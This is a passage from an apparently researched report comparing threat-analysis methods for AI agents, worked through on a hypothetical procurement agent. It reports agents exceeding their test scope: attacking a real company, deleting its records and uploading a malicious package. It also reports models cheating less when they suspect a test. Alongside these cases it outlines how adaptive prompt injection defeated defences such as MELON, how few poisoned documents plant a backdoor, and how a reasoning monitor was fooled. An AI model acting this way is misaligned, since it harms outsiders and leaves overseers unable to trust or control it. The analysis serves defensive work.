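The agent's memory is one box on the diagram, but its contents can change the route an invoice takes. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) tampered with the history log of one prototype agent that monitored a network. The agent's updates slowed and its computing load rose. The test was small, but ordinary notes could have similar effects without an attacker. If the procurement agent stored a note that a certain supplier always sends its invoices twice, it might skip a genuine second invoice.

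Zambare and colleagues criticise older threat-modelling methods, including STRIDE, for treating a system's architecture as static. The same criticism applies to survivable network analysis.

The model may also change, sometimes at short notice. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) cites a finding that most observed migrations from a retired hosted model happen after its retirement date, when requests to it already fail. A company that switches this late has little time to repeat the analysis first. The replacement can also be invisible, as when Anthropic's filters sent some of Fable 5.1's test runs to an older model.

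### Clear boundaries in an unbounded network

Mead and colleagues at the SEI describe a shift to "unbounded networks", in which no central authority has control and each organisation sees little beyond its own part. Yet their method requires a system with clear boundaries and known connections, and they do not explain how to meet that requirement in an unbounded network.

Analysts can draw the boundary around what the client controls and treat everything outside it as a possible source of intrusions. This worked for Sentinel, and it works for the procurement agent as long as the delivery scheduler is the only outside tool. Mead and colleagues allow a less detailed analysis of large systems, but analysts still need to know every connection. An agent that can browse the web or install tools makes new connections across the boundary as it works, so analysts can't list them all beforehand.

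### Tracing what the permissions allow

Analysts can avoid predicting the agent's route by tracing everything its permissions allow. They start with the model and add each component that the agent can change or operate. Then they add whatever those components can change or operate, and continue until nothing new appears. If *R\** is the resulting set and *D(r)* is the set of components that the agent affects in run *r*, then

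*D(r) ⊆ R\** for every run *r*

If the analysis assumes the worst case, the order of the steps, the contents of the memory and the choice of model no longer matter. Jha and Wing handled events of unknown probability in much the same way.

With its original ten permissions, the procurement agent gives

*R\* = {M, E, C, V, K, S, Y, T}*

The credential service, T, is included because the payment tool fetches its keys there. Once the company withdraws the permissions to edit contracts and supplier records, C and V are no longer included, and no run can alter them, even one that nobody has imagined.

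This guarantee holds only if the list of permissions is complete and the bank and databases enforce it. A sub-agent with its own credentials would break the guarantee. The six agencies advise organisations to stop agents from changing their own privileges, to require a recorded grant and an expiry time for any delegation, and to allow only tool versions on an approved list. A company that enforces these rules has something close to the fixed diagram that the SEI's method needs, at least for what the agent can do.

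However, the trace marks too much. It includes the credential service even though the payment tool may only ever request one kind of key. For an assistant that can run any command on an employee's laptop, *R\** would contain every account the employee is logged in to. The warning is accurate, but the company can't tell from it where to start. It can shorten the list safely only by withdrawing permissions.

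### Sampling runs

Analysts can also record many runs and see which routes the agent takes. The difficulty is knowing what to conclude about a route that never appears. Suppose that a run has probability *p* of paying an invoice without opening the contract. The chance that *n* independent runs all avoid this is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

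*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without the path | Upper bound on its frequency | Cases this would allow in 10,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A sequence missing from all ten of Yagubyan's runs of a task could still occur in a quarter of future runs, though the true frequency may be far lower, or zero.

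A small sample is enough for step 2. One day's log of 60 invoices has about a 95% chance of showing any given component that at least 5% of invoices pass through. If the log shows the agent consulting its memory before some payments, the analysts learn that K has a larger role than their single trace suggested.

Bounding the rate of rare, expensive mistakes takes many more runs. To lower the bound to one bad payment in 15,000 invoices, or one a year, the company would need about 45,000 clean runs. That is three years of invoices, and the tools and the model would have to stay the same throughout.

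The formula also assumes that runs are independent and happen under the same conditions. Memory undermines these assumptions, because a note stored on Monday can affect every run on Tuesday. Testers can restore the same memory before each run, but their results then apply only to that memory. They also need a full record of the agent's state to repeat a run, and Baek and colleagues found that incomplete records of this kind made the security studies they reviewed harder to reproduce. The six agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, which makes logs of real work better evidence than staged tests.

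### An attacker chooses the invoice

The bound fails completely against an attacker. The frequency *p* is an average over the invoices that normally arrive:

*p = Σ P(x) · p(x)*

where *P(x)* is the share of invoices with content *x*, and *p(x)* is the chance that the agent takes the harmful path when it reads that content. Suppose that a certain sentence makes the agent pay a fraudster nine times out of ten, but no honest supplier would ever write it. Its share of normal invoices is zero, so it adds nothing to *p*, and a million honest invoices would produce a perfect record. The fraudster then sends an invoice with that sentence, and the chance of a theft is 90%.

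Mead and colleagues noticed a similar problem in 2000. Engineers who design fault-tolerant systems calculate how much redundancy they need from the statistical distribution of each kind of failure, but Mead and colleagues doubted that anyone could know such distributions for failures that attackers cause.

Testers can put known attacks into the sample, but the bound then covers only attacks like those. Sampling is therefore useful in step 2 for finding what ordinary work depends on, but analysts should use the trace of permissions in step 3 to find what an intruder could damage.

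### When to repeat the analysis

Four kinds of change should prompt a company to repeat the analysis, though not always all of it. A memory policy here means the rules on what the agent may store, how long it may keep it, and who else can write to its memory.

| Change | Trace of permissions | Sampled runs | How the company can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, removed or redefined tool | Repeat | Start again | Compare the tool's definition with a stored copy and replay a few test calls |
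| New or wider permission | Repeat | Start again | Ask the bank and each database what the agent may currently do |
| Different model | Still valid | Start again | Record the model's name and version with every run |
| New memory policy | Repeat if it gives anyone new access | Start again | Review the settings after each update to the agent's software |

Replacing the model does not invalidate the trace of permissions, because the trace never relied on the model's behaviour. Individual notes in memory are not on the list of changes that require a new analysis, because they are added too often for the company to repeat the analysis each time. If a new memory policy lets the agent keep notes for longer, the company also needs to keep its backups for longer.

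Bharti recommends rechecking a server when a checksum of its description changes, and checking the whole registry at regular intervals. In Bharti's simulation, rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next, and it could not catch new arrivals. A company with a dozen tools can check them all.

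A checksum would have missed the drift in the recommendation tool because only the tool's answers changed. The replayed test calls in the table are meant to catch such changes. *ProbeID* reports that running this kind of check at the time of use cut corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7% in a test where a trusted tool turned malicious.

Defenders of the method could fairly say that this is not new, because the SEI always expected analysts to repeat their work. Mead and colleagues say that the method applies to modifications of existing systems as well as to new designs. They place it in a spiral model of development, in which each modification starts another cycle of planning, risk analysis and building, and some cycles take only days. They also list adaptation as a fourth property of survivable systems, alongside resistance, recognition and recovery, and expect designers to revise the architecture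 as threats change.

Repeating the relevant steps of the analysis works well for changes that the company makes itself. The company can repeat them before it adds a payroll tool to the agent, just as CarnegieWorks could have done before adding a module to Sentinel. This works less well when the owner of a tool or the provider of the model makes the change, because the company has to notice the change before it can repeat any steps.

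The SEI's procedure also requires seven to nine people to meet for several sessions, and no company would arrange that every time a tool's description changed. A program can repeat the trace of permissions with less effort if someone has recorded the permissions in a form it can read. People would then need to meet only when the trace reached something new or when the company's essential services changed.

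However, repeating the analysis does not address variation between runs. The agent can take different routes for two consecutive invoices while its tools, permissions, model and memory policy stay the same, so there is no change to prompt a new analysis.

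## When the harm comes from no known attack

Survivable network analysis also assumes that analysts can draw a representative set of intrusions from experience. The SEI took its intrusions from CERT's records of real break-ins, and the procurement agent's scenarios came mostly from attack catalogues and published cases. Such a list is useful as long as the next incident damages the system in much the same way as earlier ones, which is less certain when the system includes a language model. Attackers can reword a known attack until it gets past a new defence, a flaw may have entered the model during training, and the agent may do damage when nobody is attacking it.

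### Attacks written for a particular defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a user's own attempt to make a model break its developer's rules. The original tests of most of these defences had found almost no successful attacks, but those tests used fixed lists of old attacks or generic search programs.

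Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. In the automated versions, a program proposes a hostile text, scores how close it comes to working and uses the score to write a better one. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. These are five of the results for prompt injection:

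| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the tool calls | 95% |

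With a fixed set of attacks, the first two had let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign 2%.

The attack on MELON is the most instructive for an analyst. On its second run, MELON asks the model only to summarise what the tools returned. If the model still makes a tool call from the first run, hidden instructions probably caused it. The successful attack included a line telling any system that was only summarising to ignore the instructions, so the second run showed no sign of the attack. CERT-style records could not have contained that line, because nobody had a reason to write it before MELON existed.

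The traces from step 3 remain fairly reliable despite this problem. In I1, the false invoice damages the same components whatever its wording. The Survivability Map is less reliable. If the company bought an injection filter and listed it under current resistance, a good score against old attacks would make that cell look much stronger than it is.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, the detector's confidence scores, which a fraudster might not have. They also think detectors are worth using against unsophisticated attacks. The SEI took a similar view of firewalls. All 12 defences try either to detect hostile text or to keep the model from following it. None restricts what an agent is permitted to do, so the results aren't evidence against a payment tool that looks up account numbers itself.

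In one set of tests, human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Automation has since improved. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building a system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic judged its own success, and the comparison covered filters for questions about biological weapons, not prompt injection. If automated systems also come to match human attackers at prompt injection, it will become cheaper for companies to test their agents and for criminals to attack them.

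Some attacks have also become harder. The UK government reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed minutes to find a jailbreak that worked on almost any request in one generation of models, and several hours in the next. They could still get past every system they tested. Several hours of work would deter a casual fraudster, but not one who expected to steal a large payment.

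### A flaw inside the model

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. An architecture diagram shows all of them as one box. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much training text an attacker must control to plant a backdoor in the weights.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and generally gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (word fragments). The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger while writing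 normally without it.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model read 260 billion, so the attacker's share of its training text was

*250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%*

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For this model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could plausibly write 250 web pages, though the attack would work only if the developer included them in the training data.

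Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training. They taught an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the trigger worked, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

However, a model that writes gibberish is much less dangerous than one that pays a thief. The study did not test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. Further training on clean text did weaken a similar backdoor. The study also did not establish whether an attacker would need more documents to make an agent take a harmful action in particular circumstances.

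For the procurement agent, the trace of permissions already covers the damage a poisoned model could do, because it assumes the worst about M. Tracing how the attack got in is harder. The attacker might have published the documents that poisoned the model years before the company bought the agent, and those documents would not have passed through any other component on the diagram. The trigger could be an odd product code on an invoice, which testers would have to guess.

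Recovery would be difficult too. Going back to an earlier version of the model would not help if that version had been trained on the same documents, and a rival developer's model might have been trained on them as well. Mead and colleagues list "system diversification" as a way to resist attacks. The conventional payment program, which contains no language model, would provide more diversity here than a second model.

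### Damage without an attacker

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had disclosed three of them in July. Nobody had hijacked the models. Their task was to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

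During an exercise against a fictional target, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name, downloading its users' data in bulk and deleting records. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the names matched and the company's systems were within reach. It attacked the same company in four separate runs. When Anthropic replayed parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

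Claude Mythos 5 went to greater lengths. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, a public library of Python software, and first looked for ways to pay for a phone number so that it could open an email account. When that failed, it found a free disposable address, used it to register, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database.

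These models had been told to attack something, and they ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The procurement agent hasn't been told to attack anything, but it could make a mistake like Opus 4.7's. If two suppliers have similar names, it might pay the wrong one, since both are on file and it has permission to pay either.

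Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case, in which AISI had deliberately connected the test to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

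Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents changed within weeks. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and had read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It found no single cause in their training. The company that lost its records would have had to start restoring them long before anyone agreed on why they had disappeared.

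### What testing before release can miss

Developers test models before release partly to find behaviour like this, but Anthropic's tests found nothing so severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Anthropic has since added one and thinks other gaps probably remain. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Testers could measure this improvement only because they had learned from the incident what to test.

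A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought, so a more relevant measure is how often test awareness affects its choices. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's reviewers linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

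A small experiment suggests that the effect could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stronger safeguards, a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

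Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *a* when it recognises a test and at rate *b* otherwise, and that it recognises a share *s* of the tests. Then

*measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b*

With *s* = 96%, *a* = 7% and *b* = 34%, the tests would show misbehaviour in about 8% of runs, less than a quarter of the rate in real use. The three input values come from unrelated tests, so the result only illustrates how large the error could be.

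Test awareness can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in real use. In Anthropic's recreation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have been more careful with a real company. A developer therefore can't correct for test awareness just by assuming that real behaviour is worse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

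Test results that show no harm need similar caution. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but the models could tell tests from real deployment. AISI has tried to make the two harder to tell apart with a tool that imitates real deployments more closely. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for dangerous behaviour, argues that outside evaluators also need access to a model's internal workings, because a model may suspect a test without saying so in its written reasoning. A company that rents a model over the internet normally has no such access.

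Developers can train against a failure that testers find, but the improvement may not carry over to other situations. Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic did find that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of the training. Even so, a finance director can't assume that a model trained to respect the limits of a cybersecurity exercise will be equally careful with contracts.

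### Rewriting a scenario from its effect

The SEI's method partly addresses all of these problems, because analysts using it judge attacks, failures and accidents alike by their effects. In step 3, they can write down the damage first and leave the cause open.

Scenario I5 started from a cause, the agent overwriting contracts to finish a renewal job. If it started from the effect instead, it would read "contract records are wrong".

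Analysts can trace a wrong price forward from the contract repository, C, to the payment. If the recorded price is too low, the agent refuses genuine invoices, as it did in I5. If it is too high, the agent approves overcharges, which the original scenario did not cover and suppliers are unlikely to complain about.

Starting from the effect also reopens a row of the Map that seemed finished. Once the company withdrew the agent's permission to edit contracts, I5 could no longer happen. But the contracts could still be wrong. A buyer might mistype a price or approve a renewal that the agent had drafted with the wrong terms. A thief might use a buyer's password, or a software update might damage the repository. The two versions lead to different recommendations:

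| | Resistance | Recognition | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The agent overwrites contracts" | Have a buyer approve each renewal | Alert staff when the agent refuses unusually many invoices | Restore the earlier versions; pay the refused invoices by hand |
| "Contract records are wrong" | Limit everyone who can edit contracts; keep old terms when adding new ones | Compare every changed price with the signed contract; keep the alert | Lock the repository; pay urgent invoices from signed copies; restore records that differ |

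The alert on refused invoices would miss a price that was too high, but a comparison with the signed contract would catch an error in either direction. Staff could also start the recovery without knowing who or what had changed the records. They would need to find the cause before unlocking the repository, or the same fault might damage the records again.

One check can therefore cover causes that nobody has listed. Each evening, the company compares payments with the clerks' copy of the supplier records. This would catch a payment to an account missing from those records, even if the cause were a poisoned model or an injection written the day before.

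A check on effects also does not rely on the agent's explanation of what it is doing. When Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents, a monitor that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. Monitors that block dangerous actions reliably caught this behaviour.

Thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 concluded that the definition of a breach should include harmful behaviour, such as unsafe recommendations, as well as security violations (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, 2026). They also called for an analysis of causes and effects across the whole system before anyone approves an agent, because agents can behave differently when linked to other agents than when tested alone.

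Starting from effects does not tell the company how likely each one is. If *c* stands for any cause the analysts have listed, they know only that

*P(effect) ≥ the largest P(c)*

Suppose they estimate a 5% chance each year that a buyer's mistake corrupts the contracts and a 2% chance that a software update does. The chance of wrong contracts is then at least 5%, and causes they haven't thought of can only raise it. To decide how much to spend on a check, the company would want an upper limit, which the formula can't provide. The Survivability Map gave no likelihoods for intrusions either, but analysts had a sense of which attacks were common from CERT's records. The method has no comparable record of accidents with AI agents.

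The company also cannot be sure that its list of effects is complete. The five scenarios produce only two effects on payments: money goes to the wrong account, or a supplier goes unpaid. Neither covers paying the same invoice twice or emailing one supplier's prices to another, and the agent could still do both with its remaining permissions. Analysts can reduce such gaps by asking, for every component, what would happen if its contents were wrong, missing, late or public, but they still have to imagine the answers.

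The choice of mission narrows the list further, because analysts look for damage to the organisation they work for. Anthropic lost none of its own services when Opus 4.7 deleted a stranger's records, so a list of threats to Anthropic's essential services could easily have left the incident out. If the company with the procurement agent wants the analysis to cover harm to outsiders, it has to include avoiding that harm in the mission in step 1.

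## STPA-Sec as an alternative, and how it fared in a 2026 wargame

STPA-Sec is the security version of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use to find hazards in aircraft, railways, cars and other complex systems. Analysts first list the losses an organisation cannot accept, then work back to the commands that could cause them, and consider attackers only at the end. Survivable network analysis, by contrast, normally begins its third step with intrusions, though analysts can adapt it to start from effects.

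### From losses back to commands

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. Analysts list the losses, meaning any harm, damage or cost that the people concerned will not accept. They then identify hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands whom. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. Its commands are called control actions, and it receives feedback about their results.
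3. They work out how each control action could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it when needed, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for the wrong length of time.
4. They write loss scenarios that explain why a controller might do this, for example because it has a false picture of the thing it controls.

In STPA-Sec, these scenarios include attacks. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so one fix may prevent both.

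### Releasing a payment

Two losses are enough to try STPA-Sec on the procurement agent: the company loses money, or its suppliers stop delivering. The matching hazards are a payment the company does not owe and an approved invoice left unpaid after its due date. In the control structure, staff instruct the agent, the agent commands the payment tool, and the tool instructs the bank. The bank's confirmations return along the same path.

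Releasing a payment is one of the agent's control actions. It can be unsafe in all four ways:

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The agent does not pay an approved invoice | Someone or something has changed the contract price |
| Harmful when given | The agent pays a fraudster | A false invoice or a planted note |
| Harmful when given | The agent pays the same invoice twice | The bank's confirmation never arrived |
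| Wrong time or order | The agent pays before checking the contract | The model took a different route on this run |
| Wrong duration | A standing order continues after the contract ends | Nobody told the agent that the contract had ended |

None of the five earlier scenarios, I1 to I5, covered the double payment. Analysts using STPA-Sec would probably find it, because they have to consider what the agent does when feedback is missing. They can also start without a list of known attacks. The agent had eight permissions left after the company withdrew two, so analysts have 8 × 4 = 32 questions to answer. Some will have no sensible answer, such as how long a single payment should last, and others will have several.

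STPA-Sec also suits a language model because it treats the model as part of a controller. A harmful command from an agent belongs in the STPA-Sec table whether or not anyone has attacked the agent, whereas survivable network analysis covered I5, the overwritten contracts, only because the analysts thought to add it. The summary of a 2025 Security BSides Las Vegas talk, *Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec*, likewise warns that AI systems can fail dangerously without ever "breaking".

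The table is less helpful with I4, in which a thief uses a stolen bank key and the agent gives no command. Analysts would find that attack only if they also asked why the bank might receive an order the agent never sent.

### Staying safe and staying in service

Ellison, Goodenough and colleagues (2008) explain in *Survivability Assurance for System of Systems* that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, only has to show that the system stays in a safe state. A survivability case must also show that the system works properly despite threats and errors. For example, a payment agent that refuses every payment will never pay a thief, but it also fails to make legitimate payments.

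STPA-Sec comes from safety engineering, but it does not have to favour an agent that does nothing, because analysts can count unpaid suppliers as a loss. None of its four stages requires them to rank services, decide how long each can stop or look for a manual alternative. It also has no counterpart to the Survivability Map's recovery column. Analysts can add recovery measures themselves, but the four stages include no check that they have done so.

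### The drone wargame

The SEI's March 2026 wargame tested STPA-Sec on a system run by an AI agent. In the scenario, a swarm of drones watches the perimeter of a military base. One human operator tells the agent what is needed. The agent works through a tool server, and a flight control system steers the drones. A computer vision model identifies what appears in the camera footage, and the operator receives alerts and status reports.

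The defending team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections. The attacking team used a modified version, partly because the SEI had criticised AI red teams for concentrating on the model and neglecting real harm. The attackers did not know how the system worked inside, so they reasoned about what any such system must do. They came up with five responsibilities:

- planning the mission
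- avoiding obstacles
- turning the plan into actions
- keeping the drone stable and on its route
- recognising what to report

All five existed in the defenders' design. The attackers looked for commands that could go wrong under each and preferred attacks that would work against many different designs.

Both teams identified the same four losses but listed them in a different order. The defenders put loss of life first, followed by equipment, the mission and sensitive information. The attackers started with information and the mission. The teams also found most of the same hazards, but the defenders missed one, a drone that becomes uncontrollable. Walsh and colleagues note that hazards do not depend on how a system is built, so the defenders could have found this one without knowing the attackers' plans.

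Walsh and colleagues describe three attacks in detail. All aim at the same unsafe control action, a drone that raises no alert when an unidentified person is present:

| Attack | Protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise intruders as friendly troops | Markers that identify friendly troops to the cameras | Fails |
| Give intruders patterned patches that confuse the vision model | Special training and input processing, which the defenders considered | Needs a practical test |
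| Create ambiguous sightings that draw the drone away from the real threat | None | Succeeds |

The diversion works without breaking or deceiving any component in the usual sense, because the drone investigates ambiguous sightings as its designers intended. A team that tested only the vision model might never have considered the diversion.

The attackers produced 21 attacks. Twenty were relevant to the defenders' system, 11 were unanticipated by the defenders, and 10 succeeded at least partly. Walsh and colleagues name 20 of the 21, and only two are clearly aimed at the language model: prompt injection through the physical surroundings and poisoning of its memory. The others include draining a drone's battery, jamming its radio and overwhelming the operator with alerts. This range of targets supports their conclusion that STPA-Sec directs red teams towards the whole system.

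Their conclusion that it enables defenders to anticipate attacks is harder to judge, since the defenders missed more than half of them. That might still be a good result, but both teams used versions of the same method, so the exercise offers no comparison with another. The teams may also have shared blind spots, and an attack that neither imagined would not appear in the totals. The SEI ran only one scenario and judged most outcomes on paper. Walsh and colleagues present this partly as a benefit, because the exercise showed which protections needed practical testing.

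The outcomes also show whether an attack worked, but not how soon the drones could resume surveillance, which a survivability analyst would also have wanted to know.

### What other STPA studies found

Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical AI company whose researchers use an agent they do not fully trust. The analysis listed six losses and 18 hazards, then followed one loss and one hazard, both concerning the theft or leak of the company's code. It found causes in the organisation as well as the software. For example, staff might detect a problem but delay shutting the agent down because they want to finish urgent research. In another scenario, the agent's memory survives a reset because of a bug, and nobody checks that the reset worked.

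Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured discussions may miss. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison was with an earlier safety argument for the same scenario, and its authors had not meant that argument to be exhaustive. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

In response to STPA's reputation for being slow and expensive, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and fixing these in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That made the work worthwhile for Google, but a small company with one invoice agent might reasonably find five months too long.

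Doshi and colleagues turned the results of such an analysis into rules that software can enforce. For their calendar agent, they list everyone the agent affects, including other people at a meeting, and what each person values. They then reverse each value to get a loss, so if coworkers value prompt notice, the loss is a late update. The resulting rules fall into four groups: actions to block, actions to require, actions to allow without asking, and actions that need a user's confirmation.

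The required actions are useful for an essential service because narrow permissions can stop the agent from paying a thief but cannot make it pay a supplier. A rule that every approved invoice must be paid within two days would cover the missing action in the first row of the payment table. Software outside the agent could check whether it follows the rule and alert a clerk if it doesn't.

Doshi and colleagues checked their calendar rules with Alloy, a tool that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found ways for private information to leak when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. These results are for a small formal model with correct labels, and they had not yet tested the rules on a working agent.

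In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a coding agent that changes an AI developer's own software. They wanted to know how people could lose the ability to restrict, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time. They built a model of a generic developer from public documents and applied three methods to it.

With STPA, they found that a safety team might stop the agent too late even though the stop command works, either because the decision takes too long or because the warning is delayed. They also wrote some constraints in two parts, one to prevent a hazard and another to specify the response if it occurs anyway, which brings some recovery into STPA.

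A second method, STECA, looks for gaps in early descriptions of a system. It showed that the public documents named someone who could expand an agent's use before an audit but nobody who could reduce it. Developers may have such a person without saying so. The third method, FRAM, examines how ordinary variations in work can combine to cause harm. In one of its four patterns, reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code and end up confirming the explanation instead of checking the code. A clerk who approves payments from the agent's summary could make the same mistake.

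Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of this happens in practice. They also acknowledge that other analysts might draw different diagrams and find different hazards from the same documents. They left their findings unranked because they lacked data on how often each problem occurs and how serious it is. A company using STPA-Sec could likewise end up with a long list of hazards and no obvious way to decide which to address first.

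### MAESTRO and the layers of an agent

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced MAESTRO, which starts from an agent's technology. Analysts divide the system into seven layers, check each against a list of threats, and then look for attacks that cross layers. They rate each threat by likelihood and impact before choosing protections. The procurement agent might fit the layers like this:

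| Layer | Part of the procurement agent | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The model | A hidden backdoor |
| 2. Data operations | Memory, contracts and supplier records | Altered data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software around the model | Malicious code in a library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers | An intruder who moves between machines |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The log | False monitoring data |
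| 6. Security and compliance | The credential service | A compromised security agent |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Email, the scheduler and the payment tool | Misuse of a tool |

The lists remind analysts of parts they might overlook, such as the log, which none of the five scenarios attacked. They cover training data and the model's supply chain, and include misaligned goals as well as deliberate attacks. But the layers do not show what the company depends on. The supplier records, its essential asset, are in the same layer as the agent's memory, which the company can erase. The impact rating could distinguish them, but only if someone has already worked out what losing each would mean.

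The categories can also be hard to apply. Zambare and colleagues mapped the parts of their network-monitoring agent to MAESTRO's seven layers, but the layer column in their table of threats contains entries such as "Memory + Reasoning" and "Planning + Reasoning", which are not among the seven. Their tests did slow the agent down, so the threats were real even if it was unclear which layers they belonged to.

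The scheme has since changed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open review in June, has ten layers in three groups and places more emphasis on governance, monitoring and identity. Companies that used the first version may need to sort their components again.

### People and procedures

The SEI developed its own successor to survivable network analysis, the Survivability Analysis Framework, for work that spans several organisations. Ellison, Goodenough and colleagues describe it in their 2008 report, and *Survivability Analysis Framework* (Ellison and Woody, 2010) presents it again with the benefits from pilot use. Survivable network analysis already counted people as part of the architecture, and the newer framework records what they do at each step of a business process and who is in charge.

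The main example follows a heart patient from a doctor's appointment through blood tests to a treatment plan, in 19 steps. For each step, analysts record what must be true beforehand, what people and machines do, and what should be true afterwards. They then choose the critical steps, in this case those involving the laboratory, and list how and why each could fail. Separate tables list the people and resources each step needs and who makes the decisions, which shows where responsibility passes from one person or organisation to another.

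The framework also covers problems that build up between steps. In the medical example, a broken testing machine delays results for many patients. If the connection to the hospital then fails and the laboratory runs out of storage, results may be lost, even though staff could have managed each problem separately. A step can also cause problems by handling a fault badly. If a program replaces a missing value with a default, the next step may treat the default as a real measurement. Similarly, an agent could guess a missing delivery date and make a payment based on the guess.

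Early users of the framework found that most descriptions of business processes showed an ideal rather than what people actually did. For the procurement agent, a table of people might show that the clerk who approves large payments is also the only one who can use the bank's website. The company would lose its approval check and its manual way to make payments whenever that clerk was away.

### Combining essential services with unsafe actions

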